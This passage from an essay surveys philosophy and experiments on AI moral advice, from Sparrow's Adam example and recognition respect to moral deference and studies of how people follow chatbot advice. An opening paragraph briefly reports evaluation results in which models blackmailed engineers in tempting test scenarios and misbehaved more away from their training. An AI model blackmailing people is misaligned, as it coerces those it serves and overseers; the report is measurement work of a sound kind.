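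A second experiment provides stronger evidence, because the training did not resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. According to the summary, 3 million tokens of this advice improved the model's own conduct as much as 85 million tokens of text that imitated the test. Practice in advising people evidently affected how the model itself behaved. Training on text that imitated the test improved scores on that test but not on separate checks of the model's behaviour.

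Human learning offers a loose parallel. The teacher's colleagues could deal with the flood because she had told them her principle. The parallel is not evidence of the mechanism in language models. Blackmail is also a morally easy case, so a model that stops blackmailing engineers may be no better at judging whether a lonely relative has been treated fairly.

A model that stops blackmailing also won't necessarily behave well elsewhere. According to Kutasov and colleagues, training on made-up situations that tempt an AI to misbehave brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. However, in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. This fits Lazar's conjecture about the ladders. Models seemed more coherent on subjects close to their alignment training, and he suspects that further away they fall back on the jumble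 of viewpoints they absorbed from text. His team has not yet tested this. If he is right, a model could reason well about blackmail and broken promises but be unreliable on problems its developers never considered.

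## Whether a moral decision can be handed to a machine

Robert Sparrow would object to letting a model settle a moral question even if developers solved these problems and the model reasoned as well about unfamiliar cases as about familiar ones. His argument, which he draws from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, does not depend on machines making mistakes. It begins with three people who need help.

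### Adam, Brian and Charles

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions, so Adam, his only child, has to decide what the doctors should do. If he tells them to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Zack is a philosopher who has spent much of his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though in his own life he has often put his family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. A friend mentions a phone app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that reproduces very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. Adam does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

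Brian struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app to work out what a mortgage would cost. Charles's car is making a funny noise. He takes it to a garage that a friend trusts and follows the engineer's advice without further thought.

Sparrow expects readers to find Adam foolish and the other two sensible. If the mortgage figure turns out to be wrong, Brian can tell himself that he did the reasonable thing. If Adam comes to believe that he chose wrongly, it will be no comfort that he used the best app available, because his remorse will be about what he did himself. Sparrow's explanation of the difference runs roughly as follows:

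1. Anyone with the right skills could solve a problem in mathematics or engineering on someone else's behalf, because the answer doesn't depend on who works it out.
2. A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, who has to answer it herself and remains responsible for her answer.
3. Other people can advise her, but the weight of their words depends on the lives they have led and how seriously they speak.
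4. A machine has no such life, and no face or body that could show whether it means what it says.
5. So a machine has no moral authority, and can advise her only in the way that a book can.

### Who has to decide

One objection to the second premise is that Brian's decision is personal too, since he will have to repay the loan. Sparrow replies that this only makes Brian legally responsible, which doesn't make the decision personal, because the law sometimes holds people responsible for what others do. If the loan could ruin someone else, Brian would also face a moral question, and that question would be personal, though the arithmetic still wouldn't be. Sparrow thinks Adam should decide for himself, but not because ethics is just a matter of opinion. If every answer were as good as any other, Adam would have nothing to agonise about.

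The example is persuasive, but Adam both consults a machine and obeys it without thinking. If he had instead phoned a wise uncle, followed his advice just as quickly and slept just as well, he would seem almost as shallow. Or suppose he had asked the app only what he should consider, and it had suggested asking what Zack would have wanted, given that Zack's books and life point in different directions. If Adam had then read his father's letters, questioned the doctors and made up his mind at four in the morning, he would not seem thoughtless, even though he had used a machine. Adam's unthinking obedience seems to be most of what is wrong in Sparrow's version.

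Sparrow accepts some of this. He agrees that asking for advice can show that a person is taking a decision seriously, and that people facing a dilemma often need facts, such as how well Zack would live afterwards, but he insists that the decision is still Adam's. That is true whoever advises Adam, so the second premise gives him no reason to prefer an uncle or a hospital committee to an app. The premise is an objection to simply obeying a verdict from any source, and hardly applies to general guidelines or lists of considerations, which leave the decision to be made.

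Adam is responsible for his decision, but advice can affect how much blame he deserves. If he had asked carefully and a doctor had misled him about Zack's chances, most people would blame him less than if he had tossed a coin, though he still chose whom to trust and how far. The app can't take over any of the blame, in Sparrow's view, because it makes no sense to imagine guilt blighting a machine's life or forgiveness transforming it. When a machine acts by itself, as an autonomous weapon might, Sparrow holds its designers or users responsible. If the stakes are high enough, he thinks their responsibility may be a strong reason not to use it.

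Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, objects to delegating moral decisions to AI systems even if their outputs are reliable and accurate. A gust of wind that destroys a house does nothing morally wrong, because wind is not a moral agent. Semler argues that existing AI systems aren't moral agents either, since they have no mental states, so delegation turns what should have been a moral action into mere behaviour. Adam does act, because he tells the doctors what to do. The objection applies more clearly to a hospital that let the app control the ventilator directly. Even then, somebody would have decided to connect it, and that would be an action. It is hard to say whether one decision made in advance can replace a thousand separate ones. Transplant centres already use algorithms to help decide who gets a kidney first, and relying partly on a general rule doesn't seem to make this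 wrong.

### Who is worth listening to

If the second premise applies equally to all advisers, the case against machines in particular must rest on moral authority. Gaita observes that some people have something to say about a subject, while others who use the same words do not. Sparrow adds that a thought can be profound when an admirable person expresses it and banal when it appears on a tea towel.

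He is right about some advice. A woman who agreed to end her mother's treatment might tell Adam, "You will go on wondering, but you can live with it." Adam's main reason to believe her is that she has been through it herself. A machine that produced the same sentence would at best be summarising what other people have reported.

Other advice doesn't depend on the speaker in this way. If Adam has forgotten to ask what his father would have wanted, the reminder is equally good from a nurse, a leaflet or an app. Sparrow accepts that anyone can explain a theoretical idea, such as how to weigh outcomes by their probability, and that its value doesn't depend on its source. But he complains that such advice too often fails to move people. This psychological claim may be less true than he thinks. The Wharton participants who preferred ChatGPT's advice to Appiah's didn't know who had written either,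 so advice can appeal to people who know nothing about the author's life. However, people who like advice in an experiment may not act on it at a bedside.

Sparrow also argues that we could not tell a wise machine from a foolish one, because machines lack expressive faces and bodies, and so neither word applies to them. This seems too strong. In the case of the man who donated sperm to his infertile son, a model gives better advice if it raises the possibility that someone felt pressured to agree than if it warns about inbreeding, and people can tell the difference without seeing a face. Sparrow, who sees little sign that ethics teachers behave better than other people, could reply that this is cleverness about ethics, not wisdom, but a clever point might still help Adam.

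A panel of ethicists is a difficult case for this part of the argument. Its members have all led human lives, but if Adam has never met them and reads their recommendation on a screen, those lives can do little to give it weight. Sparrow denies that ethical expertise exists, so he can reject the panel's authority as well. His objection is then to taking moral orders from strangers, which means it also applies to many newspaper columns.

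The comparison with a book is also less reassuring now than it was in 2021. Adam can spend an hour telling a chatbot about Zack, which he can't do with a book, and the chatbot can apply its general points to the details. That makes it more useful, but also easier to obey, because the answer seems meant for Adam.

### The person whose life is at stake

Sparrow's argument is mainly about Adam, but Zack has the most to lose. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) asks what people in Zack's position deserve. She focuses mostly on doctors and judges, who already have duties to the people whose cases they decide. She thinks that letting an AI system decide would wrong those people, even if it always reached the same conclusion as human experts.

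Her reason is that it would deny them recognition respect, a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. This is the respect people are entitled to as human moral agents, whatever their merits. Susienka thinks that when a judge sends someone to prison for life, recognition respect requires a person who understands what the sentence will do to that particular life and takes responsibility for imposing it. A judge who merely reads out a program's result doesn't do this, even if the result is correct.

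She argues that the judge loses something as well, because people who stop making hard decisions may lose the ability to make them, along with the sense that they are partly responsible for their society's laws. Following the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, she points out that knowing what a law requires doesn't settle whether to obey it. One of her examples is refusing to comply with the US Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, so following a program that perfectly predicted the Act's requirements would have meant sending them back.

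Susienka doubts that it is enough for a human to check and sign each result, because supervisors are often reluctant to overrule a system. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for something they only partly control.

Recognition respect explains what is wrong with Adam's behaviour better than Sparrow's premises do. Adam owes Zack serious thought, and the app can't do that thinking for him. Brian doesn't owe anyone that kind of thought when he calculates his interest. The person with the unannounced relative is somewhere in between, because she owes the relative some consideration, but the relative hardly has a right to a formal human decision.

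Susienka is less convincing when she objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others like them. Human judges also learn from earlier cases, and a good doctor considers survival rates. A language model with a full account of someone's situation can respond to its details, though not always reliably. And a human decision doesn't guarantee recognition, since a judge who hears forty cases in a morning may give each person little attention.

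The hardest question is how much recognition is worth if a machine is more accurate. Recognition is a serious consideration, but accuracy can sometimes outweigh it. An innocent defendant might reasonably prefer a correct acquittal from a program to a wrongful conviction by a judge who fully felt how serious it was. Susienka would not necessarily stop people from choosing an AI judge, for example if human judges have a history of treating people like them unfairly. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option when the alternative is a long delay. But she wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and thinks public deliberation should settle which ones.

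### Whether moral answers follow from one another

Sparrow and Susienka could both allow that a machine might find the right answer. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives a reason to think this would be unusually hard in ethics. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that truths are connected in a web and lies tend not to fit. If so, a language model could in principle use the truths in its training data to fill gaps and correct mistakes.

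Queloz illustrates this with a noughts-and-crosses grid containing a single cross. Suppose you know that the cross isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. You can then work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. Facts about geography support one another in a similar way.

He doubts that moral truths form a single consistent system, because he thinks value pluralism may well be correct. On this view there are several basic values, such as honesty and kindness, which cannot be reduced to one. They sometimes conflict, and there is no common unit for measuring how much of one is worth how much of another. Suppose a man is deciding whether to praise his sister's dull novel. Honesty counts against praising it and kindness counts in favour. Even if he knows that honesty should win when she is about to resign from her job, he can't calculate from this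 what he should say if she wrote the book only for her grandchildren.

When two values conflict, both can still be good reasons to act, but when two factual claims conflict, at least one is wrong. If two witnesses disagree about where a car was parked, a detective will eventually reject one account. If a man decides to be honest about his sister's book instead of praising it, kindness was still a good reason to praise it, and he may regret hurting her. So a developer who removed every inconsistency from a model's moral training data could also remove real conflicts between values that the model needed to learn about.

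Value pluralism is controversial. A utilitarian would say that honesty and kindness both matter only because of their effects on well-being, which gives them a common measure. Even if pluralism is true, much moral knowledge must carry over from one case to another, or children could never learn any. Queloz says only that moral truths are "at least partly" unsystematic. People can't rely on a complete moral system either. This part of his argument is a reason to expect machines to make mistakes, but it doesn't show that they will do worse than people.

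His other argument concerns the person who has to act. He thinks that "What should I do?" can express two questions. The first is which action the relevant considerations favour, and in principle anyone could answer it. The second is what I am going to do in light of those considerations. A woman may know that she ought to visit her uncle on Sunday but badly want to go sailing. If she still wonders what she should do, an adviser who repeats the case for visiting him doesn't settle her question.

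A person might decide always to follow an adviser with a good record. Queloz replies that she would still have to decide when and how to act. This reply is weak, because she could ask the adviser about that too. It shows that nobody else can perform her actions for her, but not that she has to weigh the reasons herself.

Queloz is more persuasive about choices that depend partly on who is choosing. Someone deciding between careers in philosophy and consulting may know all the advantages of each and still find that neither is better overall. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par" and thinks a person can make the choice rational by committing to one of them. Queloz thinks the person may instead discover what matters more to her. Either way, an adviser who just answered "philosophy" would leave out this essential part of the decision.

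Many moral questions don't depend on what people discover about themselves. If a customer receives £10 too much change, what she learns about herself doesn't affect whether she should return it. A slave owner might discover that profit matters most to him, but that wouldn't justify his actions. Queloz guards against such justifications by requiring a decision to respond to impersonal reasons as well as express who the person is. His argument is therefore strongest where good reasons support more than one answer, as they may in Adam's case.

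Queloz allows machines to contribute to a person's own deliberation. One of his examples is Kaleido, a model that generates 100 values, rights and duties for a situation, discards the irrelevant or repetitive ones, and indicates whether each of the rest supports or opposes the act. Its list could remind someone of a consideration she has missed. But GPT-4 produced Kaleido's training data, so its relevance scores mostly reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value, and don't show how important that value should be to her.

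### Four kinds of adviser

These objections all allow for some advice from machines, so much depends on how an adviser is designed. Researchers have begun to build these advisers. For example, *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes one that uses several language models.

The best-known proposal comes from Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. They point out that people often fail to live up to their own values because they lack time or information. A shopper who cares about animals, for example, can't investigate every egg producer in a supermarket. The artificial adviser would learn her values, partly by asking her questions, then gather the facts and tell her which choice fits those values. Its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do x".

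Such an adviser might also lead her to change her principles. If she asked it to apply a strict utilitarian standard, it might tell her to give most of her income to charity. She could then decide to give much more than before, or conclude that the standard demands too much. Giubilini and Savulescu see this as a way of reaching reflective equilibrium, with the machine supplying some of the cases that test her principles.

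To deal with users who have terrible values, they want moral experts to build in limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. They admit that killing or stealing is occasionally justified, but think this is very rare. But if the programmers counted withdrawing life support as killing, Adam would get no advice.

*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) raises the more basic problem that people don't have one stable set of values to enter. Their priorities change with experience and from one situation to another, sometimes for good reason. A person might sincerely tell the adviser both to avoid racial discrimination and to favour minority-owned businesses, and then face a case where the two conflict. An adviser relying on last year's answers could also apply values the person no longer holds.

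Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, opposes tailoring AI advisers to individuals. She argues that if moral deliberation is as personal as Queloz thinks, this counts in favour of general advisers. In his reply, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), Queloz agrees that his view counts against personalised advisers, but argues that general ones have fundamental limits too.

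*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* proposes a machine that checks a person's judgement. Its example is a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. because a kidney had become available. He had a few minutes to choose a patient and no time to read the charts, and he presumably liked some patients more than others. The machine would help him avoid mistakes that he himself would recognise as mistakes.

The research team first asks people which facts about patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney. In early surveys, most people rejected race, gender, religion and wealth, and accepted urgency and time on the waiting list. People disagreed about criminal records and dependants. The researchers then describe pairs of patients for whom these considerations conflict, and ask participants to choose one or toss a coin. A program learns from the answers how each person balances the considerations.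 The researchers hope it can also estimate what that person would choose with more information and less bias.

The surgeon would train the program on his own answers to hundreds of such cases. If it agreed with his choice that night, he could be more confident. If it disagreed, he would have a reason to think again, and perhaps to consult an ethics committee if there was time. He would still make the decision himself. The patients might also get more of the respect that Susienka describes, since a surgeon who passes over someone because he prefers another patient has hardly recognised them as equals. But a tired surgeon with only a few minutes to decide may simply do what the program suggests.

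Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, want advisers that inspire people to think instead of telling them what to do. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to trust him, but if he points at the window, she can see for herself. Even a joke can have this effect. Rahij likes to tease Sonja that the statistics in her latest paper are wrong, and one day the joke makes her think back over her draft and find a real mistake.

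The example is a good answer to Sparrow's point about moral authority, because Sonja learns something from a remark that Rahij didn't mean. A machine's question could likewise help Adam, even though the machine has never lived a life. Landes and colleagues favour a "Socratic" adviser, which mainly asks questions. It might ask someone ordering dinner why she might choose a vegan pizza over a steak.

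| Kind of adviser | Objections it meets | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict for the user to obey, like Adam's app | None of those above, even if the verdict is right | The user neither thinks the case through nor gives the person affected proper attention |
| Applies the user's own values | The principles come from the user, so the machine needs little moral authority of its own | The machine still decides how those values apply when they conflict |
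| Checks a judgement the user has already made | The user decides first and can answer to the person affected | The check may become a command under pressure |
| Asks questions and suggests considerations | The user weighs the reasons, and a useful question needs no moral authority | It may be too slow in an emergency, and its choice of questions can steer the answer |

Another difficulty with a Socratic adviser is that, according to Landes and colleagues, users must take its questions seriously without treating it as an authority. Sonja usually laughs off Rahij's joke, but if a colleague with extensive training in statistics asked whether she had used the right test, she would check. People who trust a machine enough to consider its questions carefully may soon trust it enough to obey it.

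Supporters and critics of moral advisers both compare them to satellite navigation. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* points out that drivers rightly follow it when their own sense of direction is wrong, and suggests that the danger of losing moral skills is overblown. Landes and colleagues cite research linking constant use of navigation apps to a loss of orientation skills, and think moral skills matter more because they are valuable in themselves. The right design may depend on the situation. The surgeon needs a quick check rather than a long series of questions, but Adam has more time, so the questions would probably be better for him.

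## Whether people can judge and use a machine's moral advice

A machine's questions help Adam only if he thinks about them, and a check on the surgeon's choice helps only if the surgeon can tell when to trust it. Philosophers discussed similar problems about human advisers before chatbots existed. They call it moral deference to adopt a moral view because an adviser holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. If a friend who knows about animals says that pigs can suffer, most people would simply believe her. If she says that eating pigs is wrong, it seems odd to believe her without asking why.

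### True beliefs without understanding

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) accepts that people can learn moral truths by deferring to others. She argues that people who defer still lack moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong.

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells the woman with the unannounced relative that she isn't being unreasonable, and she believes it. On Hills's account, she understands why only if she can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She must also be able to conclude that her request is reasonable when reminded that people may decide who enters their home, and to give that reason when told only that her request is reasonable. She must be able to do both in similar cases too, such as when a friend keeps phoning at midnight. The chatbot's verdict gives her none of these abilities, so she will have to ask again about the friend.

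Hills also thinks that deferring affects the moral worth of what people do. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but in her view his action has no moral worth because he doesn't respond to the reasons that make it right. This seems harsh if he asked because he badly wanted to be honest. The philosopher Julia Markovits, whom Hills discusses, points out that a patient who takes a medicine on her doctor's word is acting for a good reason, and thinks the same can be true of someone who follows moral advice.

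These arguments apply to any adviser, but a machine makes the first one more pressing. Hills holds that people develop moral understanding through practice. A friend asked to settle every small quarrel would soon tell the woman to think for herself, but a chatbot will answer every time.

Hills accepts that some people should defer, because their judgement is so poor that they should find someone who can tell them what to do. In the same way, someone who can't stop after one glass of wine should not try to copy a temperate person who would. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a reply on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, goes further. It grants that relying on moral testimony is often less than ideal, but denies that people would do better to ignore testimony they know to be reliable. That seems right, since ignoring good advice doesn't give anyone understanding either.

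### Checking a moral adviser's record

Knowing that an adviser is reliable is harder. *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (McGrath, 2011) starts from the view that there are moral facts just as there are facts about geography. If so, some people should know more of them than others, and deferring to those people should seem as normal as deferring to a geographer, but it doesn't.

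McGrath's work suggests one possible reason. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains. To check a moral adviser, a person has to know which of the adviser's past verdicts were right, and she can find out only by using her own moral judgement or by trusting another adviser. Her own assessment is of little use unless her judgement is good enough to assess those verdicts, and in that case she hardly needs the adviser.

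She also can't avoid the problem by first deciding what makes someone a moral expert. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that the answer depends on moral theory. A utilitarian might look for someone good at predicting consequences, while a follower of Kant might look for someone who never treats people merely as tools.

But the problem doesn't give her a reason to prefer her own judgement, because nobody has independently checked that either. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, reads McGrath's arguments as implying that people aren't entitled to regard their own moral judgement as more credible than other people's. In a related explanation, *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to an equal. If two people are equally good at mental arithmetic and get different totals,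 neither should simply adopt the other's answer.

Some checking is still possible. Suppose the woman writes down her first reaction to each of 20 family quarrels and has someone seal a chatbot's verdict on each in an envelope. A week later, when she is calm, she judges each quarrel again, then opens the envelopes. Her calm judgement matches the chatbot's verdict in 17 cases and her first reaction in 11. Using only her own judgement, she has learned that the chatbot is a better guide than she is when she is angry.

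This test can't reveal mistakes that she also makes when calm, and a good record on quarrels is little evidence of good advice on hospital decisions. The record may also go out of date when the company replaces the model, because the advice can then change more suddenly than a human friend's usually does. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

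### When deferring is right

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that people defer to others on moral questions all the time and are often right to. In one of Sliwa's examples, Tom and Sara's families have both offered money for the couple's wedding, but it isn't enough. Tom's parents are richer, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask them for more. They don't trust their own judgement because they would benefit, so they ask a friend. Sliwa thinks that if they kept debating after hearing the friend's answer, they might only talk themselves out of it.

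She also thinks experience can make some people better at making particular moral distinctions, much as doctors learn to read X-rays. Someone who grew up with many siblings may notice unfairness that an only child misses.

Sliwa thinks something other than deference is at fault in the cases that make it look bad. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child ought to have known already, but he is right to do what the friend says. A woman who always asks her mother what to do and blames her when it goes wrong is avoiding responsibility. Someone who gives up meat just because a friend says it is wrong has settled a controversial question by chance, since another sensible friend might have said the opposite. Sliwa compares this with owning a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake, where the owner can't settle the matter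 by believing whichever expert she happens to ask.

A chatbot could be a good adviser for Tom and Sara, because it has no stake in who pays. But it has only their account to go on, and they may describe Tom's parents in a way that suits them. A friend who has met the parents could correct for this.

Controversial questions are harder for a machine, because its training can hide the controversy. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to advise doctors from one medical ethicist's verdicts. It couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so a doctor who took its advice would have been following one ethicist, perhaps without knowing that others would have objected. A language model learns from far more people, but if it gives a single confident verdict, the user still gets only one opinion and may not know that others disagree.

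Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues more directly that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even required. Suppose a manager has to decide whether ten complaints describe bullying. She would misjudge three of them, and an experienced colleague would misjudge only one. If she insists on deciding for herself in order to grow morally, she can expect to make two more wrong decisions than her colleague would, and other people will suffer for them.

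This is a strong reply to Hills, because the people affected matter more than the manager's moral education. It would also apply to a machine that made fewer mistakes, provided the manager had good evidence that it did, but getting that evidence again raises the problem of checking the machine's record. Enoch also requires that other things be equal. If Adam owes his father serious thought, as Susienka's argument suggests, other things may not be equal for him even if the app is more accurate.

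### Whether giving reasons helps

A machine can avoid some of these difficulties by explaining its advice. The quality of an argument doesn't depend on who gives it, so the woman can assess the chatbot's reasons without knowing its record. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential. A chatbot that answers her questions and tests her objections could help her gain that understanding.

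However, she can accept a reason on trust as easily as a verdict. If she repeats that people may decide who enters their home, but can't tell whether this is relevant to midnight phone calls, she still lacks some of the abilities that Hills describes. The chatbot's reasons may also be sound but one-sided, and she can't assess considerations that it has left out.

Offering reasons therefore removes the difficulty only for people who use them. Sliwa doubts there is a sharp line between deferring and thinking critically. Even someone who trusts her doctor should think twice if he recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. Most people would question that advice, but rejecting an absurd recommendation takes much less thought than judging a plausible one.

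### What people do with a recommendation

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether people respond to the reasons in a machine's advice or just to its recommendation. In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it could sell for $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. The advice always favoured the generous option for some participants and the selfish one for others. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants then indicated what they thought should be done on a slider scored from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous).

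People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points lower than those who read generous advice. Who had supposedly written the advice made no significant difference to their answers, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT.

In the second experiment, 490 people judged either the laptop case or one about a used car, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then judged the same case again after reading its advice. During the tryout, AdviceAI answered some participants' questions well, but the researchers had told it to be useless to the others. It advised one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. On a quality scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the useless version an average rating of −33 and the good one 38.

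Yet the chatbot's poor record hardly protected participants from its influence. The researchers' estimates imply that selfish advice moved people by about 18 points whether the chatbot had been good or useless. Generous advice moved them by about 6 points if it had been good and 11 if it had been useless, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants may have thought the useless chatbot had improved, since its rating rose to about 1 after this single sensible answer.

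The third experiment, with 663 people, used only selfish advice from a chatbot that had previously answered well, and varied the reasons given for it. One version gave fairly sensible reasons, for example that the extra $100 could pay for education. Another just restated the dilemma after the recommendation. A third version gave absurd reasons, including that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated.

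| What came with the selfish recommendation | Average change in answers |
|---|---|
| Sensible reasons | about 10 points towards the selfish option |
| No reasons | about 7 points towards the selfish option |
| Absurd reasons | about 7 points towards the generous option |

The first figure follows from the averages that Landes and colleagues report. The difference between sensible reasons and none was not statistically significant. They conclude that people decide whether to defer one answer at a time, accepting a recommendation if it "seems good enough". In an independent experiment that they cite, Krügel and colleagues also found that adding a justification didn't make ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death dilemma more persuasive.

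The result is worrying, but it doesn't show that good reasons never matter. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in final answers, roughly 9 points here, so they could have missed a smaller effect. The version without reasons also repeated the higher price, which was the main reason to choose the selfish option. A reason that told people something new might have done more. The effect of absurd reasons is fairly large, but the researchers hadn't predicted that people would move the other way, so the finding should be replicated.

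### Trusting a machine less and following it anyway

People still say they trust machines less. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group of people in hiding. They then read identical advice from either a human expert or an AI. They trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame someone more for following its advice. Participants who agreed with a human adviser also tended to expect future agreement more than those who agreed with an AI.

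Machines do much better when people don't know who wrote the advice. A 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the columnist in the Wharton experiment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In another comparison in the study, a model's explanations scored slightly higher than those of ordinary people.

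*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* likewise concludes that people's trust depends on how good the advice is and whether they know its source.

These findings are compatible because they concern different things. Ratings of unlabelled advice show what people think of the text, trust ratings show what they think of the adviser, and the slider shows what they think should be done once they have read the advice. A person can distrust chatbots in general, find a particular answer sensible and change her mind because of it. Most participants in the third experiment by Landes and colleagues said that the advice hadn't affected their answers, so people may not notice its influence. Surveys that find widespread distrust of machine advice are therefore poor evidence that people will resist it.

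None of these measures shows whether the advice was correct. Raters have no answer key, so they judge the advice by how it reads and whether they agree with it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans rated GPT-4's moral explanations above human ones when they didn't know the source. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that the model's style produced the difference, and points out that undergraduates wrote the human answers. Appiah is a much more skilled writer than those undergraduates, but a newspaper column also has to entertain its readers, and a plain, thorough answer may score better with people who are asked how thoughtful it is.

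Agreeing with advice probably also affects how people rate it. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the quality of the generous advice at an average of 79 out of 100 and the selfish advice at only 39, although the same model wrote both to the same length. They seem to have been judging the conclusion as well as the argument. Yet in the second experiment, selfish advice moved people more than generous advice did. This may be partly because most people started near the generous end and had more room to move the other way. Still, it shows that people can think poorly of advice and be influenced by it.

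### One adviser for millions of people

If millions of people consult the same few models, a small bias in the models' advice can affect what a whole society thinks, whereas a person who follows a friend's bad advice makes one mistake. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends a moderate distrust of moral deference, although she rejects the usual arguments for it, including the argument from understanding. She worries that people who defer contribute less to their community's shared moral thinking. This concern is greater if everyone defers to the same adviser.

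Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured how well models reflect moral disagreement. They took dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them so that they no longer sounded like forum posts. To reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers, they kept only the 7.2% that GPT-4o-mini never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, or about 32 for each. They then asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and calculated

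Δ = |share of people who found the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that did|

Suppose 55% of forum members find an act acceptable, but a model labels it acceptable 89% of the time. Then Δ is 0.34, or 34 percentage points. If 100 people with that dilemma each asked a random forum member, about 45 would be told the act was unacceptable, compared with about 11 if they asked the model.

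Models matched people well when at least 90% of people agreed. In the most contested dilemmas, the average gap was about 34 points for the GPT models, which often gave nearly uniform verdicts, usually "acceptable". For a panel that combined all ten models, the gap was slightly smaller, at 31 points. So the models matched people least well in the cases where people are most likely to want advice.

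Russo and colleagues also sorted the values that people and models mentioned in their reasons into 60 groups. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. A model that mentions autonomy this often may give the woman with the unannounced relative a reasonable answer while rarely mentioning what families owe one another.

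The researchers' remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives the model different values to consider each time. It starts from G₀, the frequency of each of the 60 values in people's reasons. For each topic t, such as family or work, it then draws a more specific set of frequencies:

Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀)

A Dirichlet distribution is a standard way of generating sets of proportions that add up to 1. The number α controls how closely each topic follows the overall pattern, and the researchers set it to 10, which allows moderate differences. For each judgement, the program samples a few values from the topic's frequencies and weights them, perhaps 0.5 for honesty, 0.3 for loyalty and 0.2 for care. The model must then judge the dilemma by those values.

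| | People | Models without the remedy | Models with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap from people's verdicts | – | 22 points (panel) | 8 points |
| Gap in the most contested dilemmas | – | 31 points (panel) | 5 points |
| Share of mentions taken by the top ten values | 35.2% | 81.6% | 51.3% |
| Diversity of values (0 = one value only, 1 = all equally common) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

A version that used the broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory instead of the 60 values brought no improvement, so the finer detail seems to matter.

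These are large gains, but the value frequencies came from the same forum data as the test, and people elsewhere may disagree about different things. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by 2026 standards. And closely matching a forum's opinions doesn't make the advice right, since a majority can be wrong.

Under this remedy, a thousand people with the same dilemma would together receive a realistic range of answers, but each would normally see only one, based on values that a program had picked partly at random. Russo and colleagues suggest that a model could set out several moral perspectives in a single reply. If Landes and colleagues are right that people mostly follow the recommendation, a reply that ends by recommending one side may not broaden a user's thinking. Neither team tested this.
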